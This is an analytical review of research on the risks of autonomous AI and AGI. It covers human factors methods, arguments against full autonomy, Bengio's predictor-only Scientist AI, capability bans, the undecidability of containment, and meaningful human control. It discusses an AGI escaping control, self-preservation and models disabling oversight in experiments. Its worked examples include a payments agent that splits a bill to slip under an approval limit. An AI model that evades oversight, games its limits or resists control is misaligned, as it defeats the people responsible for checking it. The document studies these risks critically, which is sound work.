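Hancock's *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions* appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2022, and the journal *Human–Computer Interaction* published several commentaries on it. According to *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (Kieslich, 2021), Hancock predicted that machines would become truly independent agents in the fairly near future. He thought this promised great benefits but also posed existential threats, and he suggested ways to prepare.

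Harper, who directs the Institute for Social Futures at Lancaster University, took Hancock's most important claim to be that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. He knew of no human factors research that shows this, and he pointed out that Hancock cites none.

He then suggested that people show self-awareness by being conscious of their intentions, discussing them with others and sometimes disowning them. A self-aware washing machine would have to be able to refuse to do the washing, or decide that it would rather do the hoovering. Learning to wash clothes better does not bring a machine any closer to self-awareness. Harper added that recent AI systems, such as search engines, succeed precisely because each sticks to a particular task.

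Harper is right that Hancock's inference lacks support, though Hancock was still writing about machines' "emerging self-awareness" in 2023. Harper's point about particular tasks is weaker now, because a single language model can translate a letter, write software and operate other programs. But doing many tasks is not the same as being self-aware, so this range of abilities does not support Hancock's inference.

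Most of Hancock's case does not depend on whether machines are aware. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways its designers did not foresee. If it also acts faster than people can follow, they cannot correct it in time, and if it runs something essential, its mistakes can hurt many people. These risks are enough to justify limits on what such a machine may do and how quickly it may act.

However, this version of the argument supports a conclusion about serious accidents, not about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Hancock's stronger claim, that an AGI would express a "will to power" and work to escape its constraints, requires the machine to have some reason to resist. Instrumental convergence would provide a reason that doesn't depend on self-awareness, but Gallow and Thorstad dispute it. The gradual replacement of workers could also lead to disempowerment, without any resistance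 from machines. Hancock can therefore drop self-awareness without much weakening his case for limits, but his case for an existential threat then depends on one of these other arguments.

In *Should humans look forward to autonomous others?* (2022), Carroll raised a question close to the one Hancock had asked about automation in 2014. Kieslich wrote about public opinion rather than when or whether machines will exceed human intelligence. He agreed with Hancock that the growth of AI is unstoppable, but thought public attitudes would affect how societies adopt autonomous agents. People may expect too much if they see mainly the benefits, or become too afraid if they see mainly the threats.

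This complicates Hancock's strategy of warning people. A frightened public might support the wrong limits. For instance, it might demand a ban on robots that look like soldiers but ignore software that decides who gets a loan.

### What human factors researchers would do about AGI

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) tried to turn the concern into a programme of work. They considered how fifteen categories of human factors method could help manage the risks of Prometheus, a hypothetical AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that every category could contribute to designing such a system, although some methods would need extending. This was a thought experiment by specialists in those methods, so it identifies possible uses but doesn't show that any of them works.

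In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) examined how much scientific study those risks had received. They searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable articles, and adding five from reference lists, they had 16. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing legal or risk-management standards, and one surveyed people's opinions. Only three of the 16 specified what the AGI would be for.

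The 16 articles covered six categories of risk:

- an AGI removing itself from human control
- an AGI receiving or developing unsafe goals
- the development of unsafe AGI
- poor ethics, morals and values in an AGI
- inadequate management of AGI
- existential risks.

These categories overlap, because escape from human control is one way an existential catastrophe might come about. The proposed remedies included confining an AGI so that it could only answer questions, setting up review boards for research, and taxing the AGI.

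McLean and colleagues excluded books, conference proceedings and preprints, although AI researchers publish much of their work in those forms. This ruled out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for instance. The review therefore shows that peer-reviewed journals had published little on the subject by 2020, and even less that was specific, but it greatly understates how much people had written about it.

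In 2023 Salmon, Hancock, McLean and seven colleagues independently answered the same three questions about the risks of AGI and what their discipline could do about them. Salmon, who wrote the summary, reported a clear consensus that AGI could seriously threaten human health and wellbeing, but the individual answers show less agreement.

Nancy Cooke, who studies teams of people and machines, does not think AGI is possible. She sees human and machine intelligence as different in kind, and would build narrow systems that each do one thing well, as a dog may be good at sniffing out drugs or bombs but not both. She thinks that even if AGI did arrive, its risks would be no different from those of guns or aeroplanes, which people can use well or badly. But Cooke also suggests using AI to monitor and coordinate large groups of people and narrow machines. Even if it did not count as an AGI, a coordinator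 with that much authority might need many of the limits that Hancock wants.

The roboticist Mary Cummings was more worried that people think AGI already exists. She described Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car seems to drive itself, and expected someone would eventually die from following ChatGPT's medical advice after it had given them good advice about an itch. In early 2023 she called ChatGPT narrow and brittle, which does not describe the best current systems well. Her worry about excessive trust does not depend on that judgement, and the problem may even grow as systems improve, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

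Gemma Read, a specialist in the design of work systems, considered existential risks the most critical and described two. In one, people ask an AGI to solve problems such as climate change and war, and it decides that humans are the cause and removes them. In the other, it looks after people so thoroughly that they lose their sense of purpose and any say in their own future. The second case matters for Hancock's proposal because the AGI does favour humans, at least by keeping them safe and comfortable. A constraint would therefore have to protect people's power to decide as well as their welfare.

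Chris Baber argued that trying to align an AGI with human values is risky because it assumes that people's values are quantities a machine can maximise. Catherine Burns thought the main danger was that machines would learn hatred and bias from people. These different views of the problem affect what to limit. Cooke would restrict which systems developers build, while Cummings's concern suggests correcting users' expectations and Hancock's suggests restraining the machine.

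The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy, *AI guardrails for human use*, is more modest than Hancock's proposal. It says people must be able to judge when to trust an AI system's output, understand what the system can and cannot do, and override it, particularly where safety is critical. People can use these abilities only if the system gives them enough time and information.

### A worked example: managing a city's traffic

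McLean, King and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems*, applied a human factors method, the "broken links" form of Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), to an imagined AGI that manages a road transport system. Analysts draw three connected networks covering the tasks, the people and machines that carry them out, and the information they need. They then break the links one at a time by supposing that a piece of information fails to get through, and work out what would happen and how to prevent it.

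The table applies these steps to an invented city, where the manager controls traffic lights, speed limits and diversions.

| Link | Result if it breaks | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance dispatcher tells the manager where an ambulance is | The lights on its route stay red | Ambulance crews can change the lights themselves |
| Sensors report air pollution to the manager | The manager sends lorries past a school | A fixed cap on lorries in residential streets |
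| The manager tells the control room that it now gives journey times more weight than before | Staff supervise a system that no longer works as they think | Such changes take effect only after staff approve them |
| The control room orders the manager to close a damaged bridge | Cars keep crossing | Staff can lower a barrier that the manager does not control |

The last link could break because a cable is damaged, or because the manager delays the order, having learned that closing bridges lengthens journeys. The barrier would work in either case, so analysts do not have to decide which is more likely. The method is therefore useful even to people who disagree about whether machines will resist human control.

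Safeguards and failures can interact, though. If the first and last links break together, an ambulance may be stuck in traffic on the damaged bridge. A related method, Net-HARMS, was designed to find risks that emerge from such interactions as well as from individual failures.

McLean and colleagues identified 363 risks that could harm the road system's safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability or economic performance. They also found risks beyond those goals, including the AGI's self-preservation, its removal from human control and mismanaged public relations.

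The number 363 is hard to interpret, though it sounds alarming, because a more detailed diagram would produce a higher count. If six people or machines in a city all communicate with one another, there are 30 one-way links, and if each link carries four kinds of information, there are 120 possible breaks. The count also does not measure how probable the failures are, and analysts forecast them without observing a real system, since none exists.

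McLean raised a further problem in his 2023 answer, which is that a traffic manager would have several goals that conflict. He suggested setting minimum and maximum priorities for them. Suppose the manager rates each plan for safety, $S$, and journey times, $T$, on a scale from 0 to 10, and chooses the plan with the highest score:

$$\text{Score}=wS+(1-w)T.$$

Here $w$ is the weight it gives to safety. A plan with low speed limits scores 9 for safety and 4 for journey times, and a plan with high limits scores 5 for safety and 9 for journey times. If both goals count equally, the faster plan scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. The safer plan scores higher only when $w$ is above 5/9, or about 0.56, so a minimum safety weight of 0.6 would be enough to ensure that it is chosen here.

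That minimum is a limit on the machine's goals. Like other such limits, it fails if the manager can change its own weights, or if its safety rating leaves out something important, such as pedestrians on roads without sensors. A maximum speed that the manager cannot change would still hold in both cases.

In a later study, *When tomorrow comes*, the same group (Salmon, Baber and colleagues) used EAST and another method to forecast the risks of an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. They thought existing defence design processes could handle most of the risks of ordinary poor performance. But two of their five categories, risks from misaligned goals and from superintelligence, were new to conventional safety management. They called for work on controls over developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system around it.

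### Slow methods and fast machines

The programme's developers doubt that their present methods will be enough. McLean pointed out in 2023 that most human factors methods describe a system at one moment and are often slow to apply, whereas he expected an AGI to learn and improve itself quickly. If the hypothetical traffic manager retrained itself every night and an analysis took three months, the system would have changed about 90 times before the analysis was finished.

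McLean also questioned methods, such as STAMP, that represent a system as a hierarchy. STAMP treats accidents as failures of control in a system where governments constrain companies, companies constrain operators and operators constrain machines. He thought future systems would probably look more like networks, in which it may be unclear who controls whom. He wanted the field to use more computer simulation, so that analysts could run many versions of a changing system. In the traffic case, they could test each night's version in a simulated city before it controlled a real one, though this would catch only failures that the simulation could reproduce.

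Read's doubts go further. She expects that people will be unable to monitor and control a superintelligent system directly through conventional displays, and thinks the system might design its own interfaces. Established ideas such as workload and usability could then become much less relevant. She would put more effort into designing social institutions and technology together, so that regulators and laws change as the machines do. But a legislature that takes two years to pass a law is even slower than a three-month analysis, so this approach also needs a way to slow the machines down or to make rules faster.

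The ergonomist Neville Stanton proposed introducing AGI in small steps, monitoring each one and keeping it reversible. For the traffic manager, this would mean stopping the nightly retraining and allowing an update only after a new analysis. In Hancock's terms, the city would be making an autonomous system more like automation again. It would lose some of the benefit of continuous learning, and a rival city that accepted more risk might have shorter journeys. But the first city's staff would be supervising the same system that the analysts had studied.

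## The case for not building fully autonomous or superintelligent systems

Stanton would let a city put an AGI in charge of its traffic if the city did so gradually and could reverse the decision. Other researchers think nobody should build certain systems, at least for now, but they disagree about what makes a system unacceptable. Mitchell et al. and Adewumi et al. object to too much autonomy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects to combining great ability with goals of the machine's own. Others would prohibit any machine above a certain level of capability.

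### Which risks grow with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues gathered product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports about AI agents, picked out the recurring benefits and harms, and grouped these under 14 values. They then considered what happens to each value as users hand over more control.

They concluded that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for five of the values: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. They saw mainly growing risk for the other nine: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness.

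Language models sometimes get facts wrong at every level of autonomy, but these errors can do more harm when the system acts on them. A simple chatbot produces a false sentence, which the user may notice. An agent that misreads the date of a meeting may book the wrong flight, cancel the right one and send colleagues the wrong date. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, because individually harmless actions can combine to do harm, and misplaced trust makes this worse.

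Mitchell and colleagues based this analysis on organised judgement. They did not count accidents at each level of autonomy, and marketing and news reports are a poor guide to how often agents fail. Their general conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is still hard to dispute, because each level adds things an agent can do without asking. But a steady rise in risk doesn't show where to stop, especially if some benefits rise too. To justify stopping short of the top level, they need a reason to think that level is different.

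Their reason is that at the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches that the developers did not foresee, and might override human control. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would offset these risks. They would allow agents that leave people some control, and think any AGI should meet the same condition.

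They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for drawing the line at self-written code, since the faulty computers hadn't written any.

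### Machines that set their own objectives

Adewumi and colleagues object to systems that can develop their own objectives and that operate without responsible human oversight. The first of their twelve arguments is that humanity faces an existential threat if a system replaces the goal people gave it with one that is detrimental to them. As evidence that systems can do this, they cite experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal.

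The argument is very short, and it omits the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki place between dangerous behaviour and a permanent loss. The experiments also fit the argument imperfectly. A model that disables oversight to achieve an assigned goal is misbehaving, but it seems to be keeping that goal rather than choosing a new one.

Adewumi and colleagues also say that autonomous weapons at level 2 of Zeigler's scale, which do not set their own objectives, would be enough to pose an existential threat without responsible oversight. So by their account, the lack of oversight matters more than where the objectives come from.

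Seven of the other arguments concern "misaligned values", such as bias, deception and cheating to earn a reward in training. The remaining four are about security, lost jobs, blind trust and the growing number of incidents. The evidence for the last comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which tracks AI incidents in the international media. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then began climbing in February 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, and reached more than 600. But far more people were using AI by then, and journalists were paying far more attention to it, so the rise is weak evidence of how dangerous any one system is.

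They also answer six objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| People slow progress down, so society would advance faster without them in the loop | People would lose their autonomy and their sense of being useful |
| Developers can make AI friendly to humans from the start | Developers already try, and their training methods have produced flattery and cheating |
| Laws, company safety frameworks and testing reduce the risks | These are worth having but do not guarantee safety |
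| Agents can learn to cooperate with people | An agent that can change its goals may stop cooperating |
| A truly autonomous agent would be ethical, because for Kant autonomy means acting on moral principle | Humans have autonomy and still fight wars and discriminate |
| Full autonomy is impossible, because a rational machine would never change its final goal | The ability to reconsider goals is a hallmark of intelligence |

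The objection that safety measures don't guarantee safety also applies to human oversight. It would be more useful to compare how much risk each removes, which Adewumi and colleagues do not do.

The last objection comes close to a premise of the usual argument for catastrophe. Omohundro and Bostrom feared a machine that would protect its original goal against every attempt to change it, whereas Adewumi and colleagues fear one that will abandon its original goal. Both machines could be dangerous, but they call for different constraints. Careful work on the initial goal would help a great deal with the first and perhaps very little with the second.

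### Coding agents as a test of both lines

A programmer can ask a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the shop's code, writes and runs a program that places a hundred test orders, then finds and fixes the fault. Such work is now routine, so it is hard to maintain that agents at the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' table have no clear benefit.

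The same agent can be more or less dangerous depending on where it runs. If it works on a copy of the shop's software, on a computer with no internet connection and no customer records, the developers don't control what it writes, but they control what its programs can reach. They can therefore still block it from communicating with outsiders. If it runs on the programmer's own laptop, with her passwords and a connection to the live payment system, Mitchell and colleagues' worry applies in full.

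Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. It could do so with an ordinary payment tool, so an agent below their line can also do serious damage. They could reply, correctly, that an agent that writes code can search for flaws in the barriers that confine it, while an agent with a fixed set of tools mostly cannot. That is a good reason to demand much stronger barriers around coding agents, but it does not show that nobody should develop them. Their reasoning better supports a line based on what an agent's code can reach than one based on whether the code is new.

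Adewumi and colleagues' line has a different problem, because what it permits depends on which objectives count. Nobody told the agent to place a hundred test orders, so it chose that intermediate objective itself. If intermediate objectives count, nearly every agent that plans is at Zeigler's level 3. If only final objectives count, ordinary coding agents are below that level, and the line permits them even with no oversight.

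It is also unclear what counts as responsible oversight. The programmer might read every change the agent proposes, or she might approve 300 of them in an afternoon without reading any. Adewumi and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe a single standard, and recommend that developers and others in each field decide how to implement oversight. This is sensible advice, since a hospital and a games studio need different checks, but it makes the prohibition weak, because a company that wants to sell an agent would help decide whether the prohibition covers it.

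### A machine that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for restricting agency itself. They say a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to be a dangerous agent. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome can be highly intelligent but have almost no affordances. A chess program has a goal because it favours winning over losing. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state how probable something is.

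It would have two parts. A *world model* would generate theories about what causes what, and weigh them by how simple they are and how well they explain the data. An *inference machine* would then answer questions by averaging over the theories. For the chance that an action does harm, the calculation is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action})=\sum_i P(\text{theory}_i\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action},\text{theory}_i).$$

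Bengio and colleagues would use this as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent is about to delete an old hospital database. One theory, with 90% probability, is that nobody uses the database any more, so deleting it has a 0.1% chance of hurting someone. The other, with 10% probability, is that a pharmacy still relies on it, so the chance is 50%. The weighted average is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the deletion. A guardrail that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the deletion.

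The Scientist AI would also distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". If a thousand web pages recommended a herb for flu, the system would treat them as facts about what people wrote and compare possible explanations, such as that the herb works or that the writers are selling it. Because today's language models first learn to imitate human writing, Bengio and colleagues think the models may pick up human deceptions and drives along with human knowledge.

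Several features should prevent the system from acquiring goals:

- Its training uses a fixed set of data, and nothing rewards it for the effects of its answers.
- It remembers nothing from one question to the next.
- Each question has exactly one correct probability, so it has no freedom to pick an answer for the sake of the result.
- Theories that contain a hidden agenda are longer, and longer theories start with lower probabilities. Ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable.

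If this works, more computing power would make the system safer by bringing its answers closer to the correct ones. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make agents less safe, because it makes them more capable of escaping control.

But training never reaches the exact answers, so a dangerous predictor might still turn up along the way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, derived a limit on the probability of this:

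$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

The possible predictors before training can be sorted into groups whose members fit the training objective about equally well. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

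They argue that $R$ is tiny because a major catastrophe would require many false reassurances that all fit together. If it took 20, and a random predictor had a one in ten chance of giving each of them, only one predictor in $10^{20}$ would give them all. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a single blind spot, say about one family of poisons, might produce all 20. They argue that $C$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. This is plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. They also specify what a method for labelling the data would have to do, but they don't supply a finished method.

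### Turning the predictor into an agent

A machine that only answers questions can still affect events if someone acts on the answers. A user could ask the Scientist AI what a skilled agent would do next to take over a rival company, and then have a simple program carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the ability to act, which Bengio and colleagues left out of the Scientist AI's design.

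Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could do this deliberately or by accident, and could also ask for help with designing a biological weapon. They propose having a second copy of the Scientist AI check questions and answers for danger, but say that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures. The 2026 mathematical result explicitly excludes misuse and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

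The concession limits what the proposal can achieve. The proposal might prevent a machine from developing goals that nobody intended, which is the danger in most of the arguments for catastrophe. It does much less to stop people who have a copy of the predictor and want an agent, and a company under commercial pressure might be as willing as a criminal to build one. Bengio and colleagues don't rule out superintelligent agents forever. They hope a Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether anyone can build one safely, partly because humanity might need such an agent to defend itself against a rogue one.

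Self-fulfilling predictions are a subtler difficulty. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the system announces that the bank is sound, it survives. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. That removes the system's influence, but the bank's regulator needs to know what will happen when customers do see it. In the 2026 version, they have a separate program choose between such predictions by explicit rules that people can inspect. This seems better to me than leaving the choice to the predictor, but somebody still has to write the rules.

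### Limits on capability

The third approach is to stop machines from becoming too capable. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls on humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Many useful machines lack at least one of these. A chess program excels at a single task, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, and a chatbot that only answers questions may know a great deal but acts only when prompted.

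Aguirre wants developers to build controllable tools that avoid the triple combination, and claims these tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Hard global limits would keep general capability at roughly the human level. People could later decide to go further, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

Autonomy, generality and intelligence are all matters of degree, so a company can move towards combining them without any single step clearly crossing a limit. It might give a chatbot a web browser, then a memory, then permission to work overnight. The coding agent that repaired the online shop already has a good deal of all three. Aguirre also criticises "human-level" as a definition of AGI, because it leaves open which humans and which abilities, and machines already surpass people at some things. A limit at roughly the human level has the same problem,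 and regulators would have to settle on particular tests before they could enforce it.

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement, whose signatories include Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support for it. Unlike calls to slow development for a fixed period, it sets no end date.

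These two conditions are separate. Scientists might agree that a superintelligent machine would obey its owners, but the public might still not want them to have one. Public support also would not make an unsafe machine safe. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, or how many scientists must agree for there to be a consensus. It is also unclear how scientists could become confident about a kind of machine that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker systems, but one of their main disagreements is whether the results would apply to superintelligent ones.

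Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the results would not carry over. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems by training and do not understand what they have grown, so the systems may end up with preferences very different from those the developers wanted. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy.

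Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent machine with such preferences would defeat any constraint, even if nobody can say how. Similarly, an amateur who plays chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. They also argue that engineers usually learn from failures, whereas the first failure with a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban, and do not think better safeguards could replace it.

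The chess comparison assumes that the two sides start equal. An amateur who starts with a queen and both rooks against a lone king will beat any program, and people would start out controlling the power stations, the factories and the machine's own computers. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the real world has no fixed rules, so a clever enough opponent will find moves that people don't know exist. This is a serious reply, but its strength depends on how far ahead the machine is, and nobody knows at what level of capability constraints would stop working.

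Carlsmith's point that people may learn from smaller failures first also counts against the claim that there will be only one chance. The case for a ban is therefore strongest if progress is too fast for people to learn this way, or if systems behave well until they are strong enough to overpower people. Even someone who thinks these scenarios fairly unlikely could support a ban, given what is at stake.

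### What the undecidability argument rules out

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that constraints on a superintelligent machine cannot work. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

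Suppose that someone did have a perfect harm checker, which could determine for every program whether running it would harm people. Take any program $T$ with input $I$, and build a new program that does two things:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If $T$ stops, it carries out some action that harms people.

For any program $T$, a new program can be written that harms people if and only if $T$ stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops. Since $T$ could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it.

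The proof is correct, but its conclusion about containment depends on its definition of the term. A machine counts as containable only if some procedure stops it whenever it would do harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A checker that blocked everything it could not prove safe would still protect people, but it would not meet this definition because it would also block some harmless actions. How much usefulness the machine would lose depends on how much the checker can prove.

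The theorem also does not prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. No general method can determine whether every program stops, but a program that counts to ten and then quits obviously stops. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very small programs called busy beavers, and mention about 40 with five states that nobody had managed to prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

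Builders can take advantage of this by writing a system in a form that makes proof easy. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains, but deny that this could help with superintelligence. They think a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty would need an unrestricted programming language and the state of the whole world as its input. That claim about which machines would be useful doesn't follow from the theorem. Engineers can also prove things about a particular program in an unrestricted language if they design it with the proof in mind.

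The practical obstacles are much greater than the theoretical one. The theorem also applies to ordinary software, such as the software on phones, which people sensibly use without a proof that it is safe. But today's AI systems are enormous neural networks that nobody designed to be verifiable, and no one has a mathematical definition of "harms people" that a proof could use. A small barrier is far easier to verify than the agent behind it. Engineers could prove, for example, that a payment program never sends more than a fixed sum, whatever the agent requests. But the proof would cover only payments that go through that program, and the agent might still persuade a clerk to send the money by hand.

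## The case for automation that people still control

Most scales of autonomy are based on the assumption that the more a machine does by itself, the less control people have over it. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good designs can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. On this view, people should worry about machines they cannot control, and a highly automated machine is not necessarily one of them.

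### Two scales instead of one

Shneiderman calls Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels "mind-limiting" because each higher level of automation gives people less control. He rates automation and control separately, so a design can be high or low on each. The table lists his examples and his four designs for a device that gives a hospital patient pain relief.

| Automation | Human control | Examples | Pain relief |
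|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Lifts, phone cameras | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a safe dose |
| High | Low | Airbags, pacemakers | Software chooses doses from sensor readings, which do not show how much pain the patient feels |
| Low | High | Bicycles, pianos | The patient squeezes a trigger to control the dose, within fixed limits |
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip supplies a fixed amount |

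Automation can increase people's control because they often care more about the result than about every step. Someone taking a photograph with a phone chooses the picture and can tap the screen to choose what to focus on. The phone sets the aperture and corrects for a shaking hand, which most people could not do as well. Surgical robots similarly let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

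A lift would be near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, since it closes its doors, moves and stops without anyone's approval. Shneiderman also rates it high in human control, because passengers choose the floor and can see where the lift is, and firefighters can override it. Hancock uses lifts as an example of people getting used to a world without operators. Both are right, because the operator lost all control while the passenger gained some. Anyone who claims that people still control a machine should therefore specify which people.

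Shneiderman accepts that some tasks need mostly automation or mostly human control, rather than a high level of both. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they enjoy doing it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. The designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed it could not fail, although it relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the system, and nobody trained the pilots to override it. But too much human control can also kill, so pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

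The pain relief designs show a weakness in the framework. With a simple trigger, the patient decides how much of the drug to take, up to a limit. In the design that Shneiderman rates high on both scales, software chooses the dose. This probably gives the patient more control over the pain but less over the drug. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still lack objective measures of control and autonomy, so his claim that a design can be high in both is hard to test.

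### Machines that choose their own subgoals

Unlike a lift, an AI agent can have many intermediate aims that its user might object to. Suppose a furniture maker tells an agent to clear its overdue bills by Friday, and lets it pay up to €5,000 at a time without approval. One bill is for €18,000, and approval might not come until Monday, so the agent adopts the subgoal of avoiding the wait and splits the bill into four payments of €4,500. The agent respected the goal and the limit that the company chose, but nobody checked the €18,000 payment, even though the limit was there to ensure that large payments were checked.

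Once a highly automated machine sets its own subgoals, people may not have a high level of control over it, because choosing its goal no longer gives them control over the means.

Shneiderman's design principles suggest a reply. He wants machines to show continuously what they are doing and to act in small steps that people can reverse. If the agent displayed its plan before paying, a manager would probably notice four identical payments to one supplier. But she would be much less likely to notice them among 3,000, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to get back. The reply therefore works best for short plans with reversible steps.

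### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a more exact account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, whose participants widely accepted the principle but had no detailed theory of it. Having a person in the loop is not enough for control, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in a decision without controlling it.

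Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, across a range of possible situations and not just the one that arises. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies perfectly but had learned to look for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a payments agent may have never paid a forged invoice because it is good at recognising forgeries, or only because it has never received one.

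The relevant reasons need not be the user's. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. Engineers can also help a machine track the relevant reasons by changing its surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane.

A system meets the *tracing* condition if at least one person who helped to design or use it understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They do not have to be present when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink.

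The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. Suppose the payments agent's developers know it cannot recognise a forged letter from a bank, but assume checking such letters is the customer's job. The finance manager accepts that payments are her responsibility, but thinks the agent checks the letters. If the company then pays a fraudster, there is a *responsibility gap*, even though everyone acted in good faith.

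These conditions help explain what went wrong with the timber bill. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can track immediate instructions perfectly without tracking the wider reasons behind them. The agent followed the instruction to pay by Friday and the €5,000 limit, but it did not track the company's reason for the limit.

A system under meaningful human control may still do great harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack could meet both conditions. By the same reasoning, a thief could meet them by using an agent that reliably steals from the bank accounts the thief chose. Meaningful human control is therefore a better safeguard against machines acting in ways nobody intended than against people using them to do harm.

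### Four properties of a controllable payments agent

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. Their examples were self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants, but the furniture maker's agent can illustrate all four properties.

The system must have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay within it. This domain covers what the system can do and what it ought to do. The agent's domain is a set of written permissions. It may pay an invoice that matches an order and a delivery, to a bank account that staff have verified, up to €5,000 per supplier per week. A weekly limit per supplier, instead of a limit per payment, would have stopped the agent from splitting the timber bill. Other limits reflect ethics more than competence. The agent could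 save the company money by paying every supplier as late as the contract allows, but the directors might forbid this for small workshops that need the cash.

People and the system must also have *compatible representations* of the task and of each other's abilities and limits. In the agent's case, this depends largely on good explanations. The finance manager has to know that the agent can read a letter from a bank but cannot tell whether it is genuine. The agent needs to represent what she means by "urgent" and how many requests she can handle. If an email asks the company to send the timber supplier's money to a new account, the message "supplier details need approval" would be accurate but unhelpful. The agent would help her more by explaining that the request came by email and that nobody has confirmed it with the supplier.

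People need enough *ability and authority* to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}.$$

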